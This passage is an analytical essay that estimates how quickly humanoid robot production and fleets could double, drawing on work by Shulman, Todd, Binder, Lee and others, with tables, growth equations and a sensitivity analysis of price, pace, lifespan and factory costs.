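Converting car production to robots by weight gives a generous estimate of robot output. Shulman conceded that cars are worth somewhat less per kilogram than high-end robots, but a $30,000 humanoid costs $375 per kilogram, 17 times the roughly $22 per kilogram implied by his figure of over $2 trillion for the car industry's revenue. Comparing factories by floor space also gives a much lower estimate. Denain and Rivière estimate that a humanoid factory makes about 0.09 robots per square foot a year and a car factory about 0.1 cars.

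| What the car industry converts | Humanoids per year |
|---|---|
| Weight, 90 million cars with half lost | 840 million |
| Revenue, at $10,000 per robot | 200 million |
| Floor space, 90 million cars | 80 million |
| Revenue, at $30,000 per robot | 67 million |
| Revenue, at $100,000 per robot | 20 million |

The floor-space figure is based on the production target of one small American factory, and a mature plant could surely build more robots in the same area. AI could also lower the price by removing much of the cost of design and management. Even so, the calculations based on money and space give a result in the tens of millions, perhaps a couple of hundred million. A billion looks like the most that the metal would allow.

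The more basic objection is that robots need precision joints, which are not car parts. A billion humanoids a year would need 6 billion planetary and 4 billion cycloidal reducers, about 2,000 times what manufacturers make now. Denain and Rivière think production could plausibly grow at most 30-fold by 2030. The reader of Todd's post who expected mass production to take 20 years added that every finished robot would need whole-body testing and calibration, but that reader had in mind a machine with 240 separate movements, far more than today's humanoids have. Reducers also don't require the clean rooms of a chip plant, so car suppliers could probably learn to make them, though this would take longer than refitting the assembly hall.

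Building Shulman's first wave of robots would rely heavily on human labor. He imagines an AI guiding workers' hands through headsets, so that people with no training could do skilled factory work. That could produce a large fleet quickly, though not through robots building robots.

### A one-year doubling time and a small fleet

Without a first wave from existing industry, a fleet that doubles every year stays small for a long time:

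| Capable robots at the start | After 5 years | Time to 100 million | Time to 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32,000 | 17 years | 20 years |
| 10,000 | 320,000 | 13 years | 17 years |
| 100,000 | 3.2 million | 10 years | 13 years |
| 1 million | 32 million | 7 years | 10 years |
| 10 million | 320 million | 3 years | 7 years |

The first column should include only robots that can do the work, which excludes the 5 million industrial arms and most of the humanoids sold so far. Each tenfold increase in the starting fleet saves 3.3 years, so converted factories matter a lot even if they don't contribute to later growth.

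Todd does the same calculation for production. If car plants can't be used, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes 17 years with output doubling every year. It would take 44 years at 30 percent annual growth, a rate he says many large companies have sustained. He guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion two to ten times faster than any in history, but he does not derive that range from data.

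### How long the whole economy would take

Binder approaches the start-up problem from the other direction, by letting the existing economy feed a small automated sector. The sector consists of factories staffed entirely by robots. It reinvests everything it makes, and investors add a fixed share of today's output every year. If K is the sector's capital, g its maximum growth rate, Y the yearly output of the existing economy and f the share that investors divert, then

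dK/dt = g·K + f·Y

K = (f·Y/g) × (e^(g·t) − 1)

Total output has doubled when the automated sector makes as much as the old economy does. If that takes q dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output, the time needed is

t = ln(1 + q·g/f) / g

With q = 3 and g = 0.6 a year, for example, diverting 13 percent of output doubles the total in about 4.5 years, and diverting 0.1 percent doubles it in 12.5 years. Binder's results are about five and twelve years. The United States now spends roughly 13 percent of its output on buildings and equipment, so that share is close to the most investors could divert. Cutting the share from 13 percent to 0.1 percent adds only about eight years, because the sector soon grows mainly from its own output.

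Binder's fuller model splits the US economy into 71 industries and keeps people's consumption at today's level. The economy cannot grow at full speed at first because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machines and metals. The machine and metal industries double within months. Power supply is the slowest-growing of the important industries, so Binder uses it to track the whole economy.

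| Assumptions, with a $30,000 robot | Power output doubles | Quadruples | Grows eightfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants run as they do now | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| Plants run day and night | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |
| Day and night, with half-year construction delays and half of output invested | 4.3 years | 6.6 years | not given |

Binder considers four to five years the most plausible range for the first doubling. In the last row, the second doubling takes only 2.3 years, as the economy approaches the mix of industries that grows fastest. So an economy with a long-run doubling time of about a year can still take several years to double for the first time.

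Tearing down or converting existing buildings and equipment would save a few months at most, since people are using most of it and much of the rest is housing. This is consistent with the car-plant argument, because power stations limit the speed of growth in Binder's model, and converting a car plant doesn't add power stations, however many robots the plant makes.

The robot fleet grows faster than the economy. It passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth if plants run day and night. These years are counted from when robots and AI can already do every job, and the estimate assumes that investors respond at once. Binder acknowledges that growth would take longer with a slower start and less time if the economy had already begun to automate.

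### Ten to twenty years from a working prototype

Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, expects a slower expansion. In his 2026 exchange with Cotra in the magazine *Asterisk*, he said it would probably take 10 to 20 years to go from the first humanoid with all the necessary human abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots.

This is compatible with a one-year doubling time, although it sounds far more cautious. Going from 1,000 robots to 100 million in 10 to 20 years requires a doubling every 7 to 14 months. Lee and Binder differ more about when to start counting than about how fast the fleet doubles. Lee counts from the prototype, while Binder counts from when the whole economy is ready for automation, and the years in between could account for most of the gap between their estimates.

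Lee gives two examples of robots that already work but are not yet widespread. Starship's pavement delivery robots seemed to him about to spread everywhere six years earlier, and although the company has grown a lot since, they still haven't. Waymo has working self-driving cars but will need years to replace most taxis, partly because building factories and getting regulatory approval take time. Neither company was selling a robot that could do almost any manual job, and demand for one might make production grow much faster.

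His point about repairs is harder to answer. A prototype might work for a few days before a motor in its elbow wears out. If nobody could repair such robots and each lasted a week, factories making 10 million a year would have only about 190,000 working at any time. AgiBot, the largest maker of humanoids in the first half of 2026, likewise told Global Times that building a working prototype, designing it for mass production and maintaining it over the long term are separate challenges (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026).

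Cotra asked whether people should simply extrapolate once capable robots exist and production doubles every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing growth and falling costs are quite predictable from that point, but said reliability is not. Cotra thinks the robots' bodies may already be nearly good enough and that their main weakness is the AI controlling them. If she is right, a software update could turn many existing humanoids into useful workers, and the starting fleet would be tens of thousands. Lee's view implies that most of those machines will be scrapped before the doubling begins.

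## One estimate worked through for three levels of robot ability

Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about how capable and how durable the first useful robots will be. To show how much capability matters, the example below runs the same calculation for three robots that have the same price and working life but do different amounts of work. The inputs are round numbers, so the results are illustrations rather than forecasts.

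### The inputs

Each robot costs $100,000 and works 8,000 hours a year, which leaves about two hours a day for charging and repairs. A person doing the same work costs $30 an hour. *The AI Industrial Explosion* also uses that rate and calls it conservative because the rate leaves out benefits, breaks and management.

- The slow robot works at a quarter of human pace, and one person looks after every twelve robots. That leaves a sixth of a person's output, or $40,000 a year.
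- The human-equal robot produces $240,000 a year.
- The third robot is twice as productive and produces $480,000.

The middle figure matches Davidson and Hadshar's $240,000, which assumes a more productive robot, shorter hours and lower pay.

The other inputs are the same for all three levels. Factories account for 20 percent of the price and last ten years. They take a year to build, so the average lag is six months. Robots last three years, and owners reinvest everything. Running costs are based on Todd, with maintenance at a third of the price each year and electricity and computing at $1.14 an hour. Together these come to about $42,500 a year.

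One equation combines these inputs with the earlier corrections for factories, wear and delay:

s·(v − m) = (g + d) × [(1 − k)·c + k·c·(1 + L·g)·e^(gτ)]

The only new symbol is m, for yearly running costs. The left side is the money the owners reinvest per robot. The right side is the number of new robots they need per existing robot, multiplied by the cost of each new one, including the factories to make it.

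### The three results

| Included in the calculation | Slow robot | Human-equal robot | Twice as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payback time, price alone | 2.5 years | 5.0 months | 2.5 months |
| Payback time with new factories | 3.4 years | 13.1 months | 8.8 months |
| Doubling time, continuous reinvestment | 2.4 years | 9.1 months | 6.1 months |
| Robots last three years, factories ten | 18 years | 12.2 months | 7.3 months |
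| Running costs | fleet shrinks | 14.3 months | 7.8 months |
| A year to build each factory | fleet shrinks | 16.5 months | 9.8 months |

Each row after the third adds one item to the row above.

The slow robot's payback time of 3.4 years is longer than its working life, but that doesn't by itself show that the fleet must shrink, because the factories outlast the robots. Over three years the robot produces $120,000 of work, which would cover a $100,000 replacement and leave $20,000 for growth. But electricity and computing cost about $27,000 over the same period, so the fleet shrinks even if the robots never need maintenance. With maintenance included, someone would have to contribute about $36,000 per robot each year to keep the fleet the same size.

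A slow robot can still be a sensible purchase. Aitu estimates that its fabric-handling robot could pay for itself in about 18 months, according to Xinhua. The newspaper 钱江晚报 reports that Aitu's chief executive puts the robots at 20 to 30 percent of a person's efficiency. At a quarter of human pace, a robot working 8,000 hours a year does the work of one full-time employee working 2,000 hours. The estimate is therefore plausible if the robot costs no more than 18 months of one garment worker's pay. The robot would have to cost less than that if the factory closes at night.

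The result for a robot that equals a human depends heavily on pay and hours. With Davidson and Hadshar's figures of $20 an hour and 6,000 hours a year, the same robot would produce $120,000 of output a year, and the fleet would take about 3.4 years to double.

### Changing one input at a time

The table starts from the human-equal robot's doubling time of 16.5 months and changes one input at a time. It ranks the inputs by the difference between the longest and shortest doubling times each one produces.

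| Input | Middle case | Values tried | Doubling time | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's pace | human pace | half to twice | 42.0 to 9.8 months | 32 months |
| Share reinvested | all earnings | half to twice the earnings | 31.0 to 10.4 months | 21 months |
| Working life | 3 years | 1 to 10 years | 33.7 to 13.5 months | 20 months |
| Price | $100,000 | $150,000 to $30,000 | 25.2 to 7.4 months | 18 months |
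| Factory share of the price | 20% | 50% to 5% | 25.6 to 9.8 months | 16 months |
| Time to build a factory | 1 year | 2 years to 6 months | 18.5 to 15.4 months | 3 months |

The ranking depends partly on the ranges used. The price range comes from Davidson and Hadshar, but the range for working life is little more than a guess.

Owners can reinvest more than they earn only if outsiders add money. The lower end, half of earnings, comes from the economics of saving. *The AI Industrial Explosion* cites estimates of 1 to 2 for a number that measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to waiting for more. In the standard model, owners reinvest everything at a value of 1 and about half at a value of 2. The paper also cites a survey by Drupp and colleagues in which more than 200 economists gave an average answer of 1.35, which corresponds to reinvesting about 74 percent. At that share,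 the human-equal fleet would double in 21 months.

A price of $30,000 gives the shortest doubling time in the table, 7.4 months. (In the simpler payback calculation, which leaves out wear, running costs and delay, it cuts the time from 1.1 years to 0.55.) But the 7.4-month figure assumes that the factories become cheaper in the same proportion. If they cost as much as before, the doubling time would be 12.6 months. This is also why the robot's price has a smaller effect in Binder's model of the whole economy.

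Building time affects the estimate least, even though its range runs from the fastest Chinese projects to an ordinary Western one. Converting an existing plant can also shorten it. Denain and Rivière report that Ford converted its three-million-square-foot Louisville plant to electric vehicle production in 8 to 10 months.

### What matters at each level of ability

The same improvement affects weak and strong robots differently. The next table uses a robot that works at half human pace as the weaker case, because the slow robot's fleet has no doubling time to shorten.

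| Improvement | Half human pace | Human pace | Twice human pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0 months | 16.5 months | 9.8 months |
| Robots work twice as fast | 16.5 months | 9.8 months | 6.7 months |
| Robots last six years instead of three | 28.7 months | 14.2 months | 9.0 months |
| Factory share falls from 20% to 10% | 32.1 months | 12.5 months | 7.5 months |
| Factories take six months to build instead of a year | 40.6 months | 15.4 months | 8.8 months |

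Speed and working life matter most when the robot works below human pace, because it is then close to its break-even point. Making the robot last twice as long shortens the doubling time by nearly a third at half human pace, but by only 8 percent at twice human pace.

Poor reliability also delays doubling more when the robots are slow. If every ten robots need one person to watch and reset them, the doubling time for robots at half human pace rises from 3.5 years to 6.7. For robots at twice human pace, it rises by about a week and a half.

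Above human pace, a robot's output easily covers its running costs and replacement, and growth depends more on factories. Halving the factory share saves about a quarter of the doubling time at every level of ability, but it becomes more important relative to robot speed as robots improve. At half human pace, doubling the robot's speed saves more than twice as much time as halving the factory share, but at twice human pace it saves only about a third more. Faster construction also becomes more important, though it saves only 10 percent even for the best robot.

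A company with half-pace robots should therefore work on making them faster and more durable before it works on construction. If a company's robots already outperform people, a cheaper factory may be worth almost as much as a better robot.

### Why separate best guesses do not multiply

Putting the best values for pace, working life, price, factory share and building time into the equation together gives a doubling time of 2.6 months. Multiplying the separate savings from each input gives 2.0 months, which is too short because, for instance, a saving on factories shortens the doubling time less once the robot itself is cheap.

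A more serious problem is that the best values may not be available together, because cheaper robots are often less able. A fleet of $30,000 robots working at human pace doubles in 7.4 months. At half human pace it takes 11.5 months, and at a third it takes 16.1 months, almost the same as for the $100,000 robot.

Building faster usually costs more. Cutting the building time from a year to six months shortens the human-equal fleet's doubling time by about a month. If building faster also made factories 13 percent more expensive, the gain would disappear, and at 20 percent the fleet would double more slowly than with a one-year build.

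Cheaper equipment may also wear out sooner. *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that its lifespan falls only a little when manufacturers cut the amount of capital by 10 or 20 percent, but falls more with larger cuts. A robot that works 8,000 hours a year may not last as many years as one that works a single shift, so the robots that work the most hours each year probably aren't the ones that last the most years.

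The links between inputs can also help the fleet grow. A slow robot that costs $30,000 has much lower maintenance and replacement costs, so its fleet would double in about four years instead of shrinking. Describing a few complete robots, each with a price, pace and working life that could plausibly go together, is safer than choosing every input separately.

### A checklist for other estimates

- What doubles? An estimate that counts robots but not the plants behind them gives a doubling time that is too short. Size matters too. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculated that a machine shop could copy itself in about five weeks, with the largest gain coming from making everything five times smaller. The finished goods would then weigh 1/125 as much, and the shop would still have to build full-size equipment.
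- Which price? A selling price includes profit and makes doubling look too slow, while a target price treated as today's cost makes it look too fast. *The AI Industrial Explosion* alone mentions a current cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars and a plausible mass-production cost below $100,000, but uses $30,000 in its main calculation.
- Which tasks can the robots do? If the estimate leaves out tasks that still need people, growth will stop when those people run out. UBTech describes its new factory in Liuzhou as "robots building robots". But according to *Weltweit erste intelligente Fabrik für humanoide Roboter nimmt die Produktion auf* (2026), an article on China.org.cn, the humanoids load and unload pallets and move materials. Final assembly uses robot arms designed to work beside people, power-assisted lifting equipment and rotating worktables.
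- Who builds the factories? Leaving out their cost and building time, and treating the whole price as ordinary robot cost, cuts the human-equal robot's doubling time from 16.5 months to 5. Suppliers count as well. A reader of Todd's post pointed out that car plants depend on several layers of suppliers around them and shut down when one part is missing.
- How much do the owners reinvest? Assuming that they reinvest everything when they reinvest only half makes the human-equal result too short by more than a year. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the example of two equal countries whose economies could grow at 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other half, the first produces about twice as much after two years.
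- Are costs held fixed? If they are, the later doublings will probably look too slow. Halving the cost of both robots and factories would shorten the human-equal robot's doubling time from 16.5 months to 9.9. If costs fall, the starting price must not already include the same savings, or the result will be too fast.
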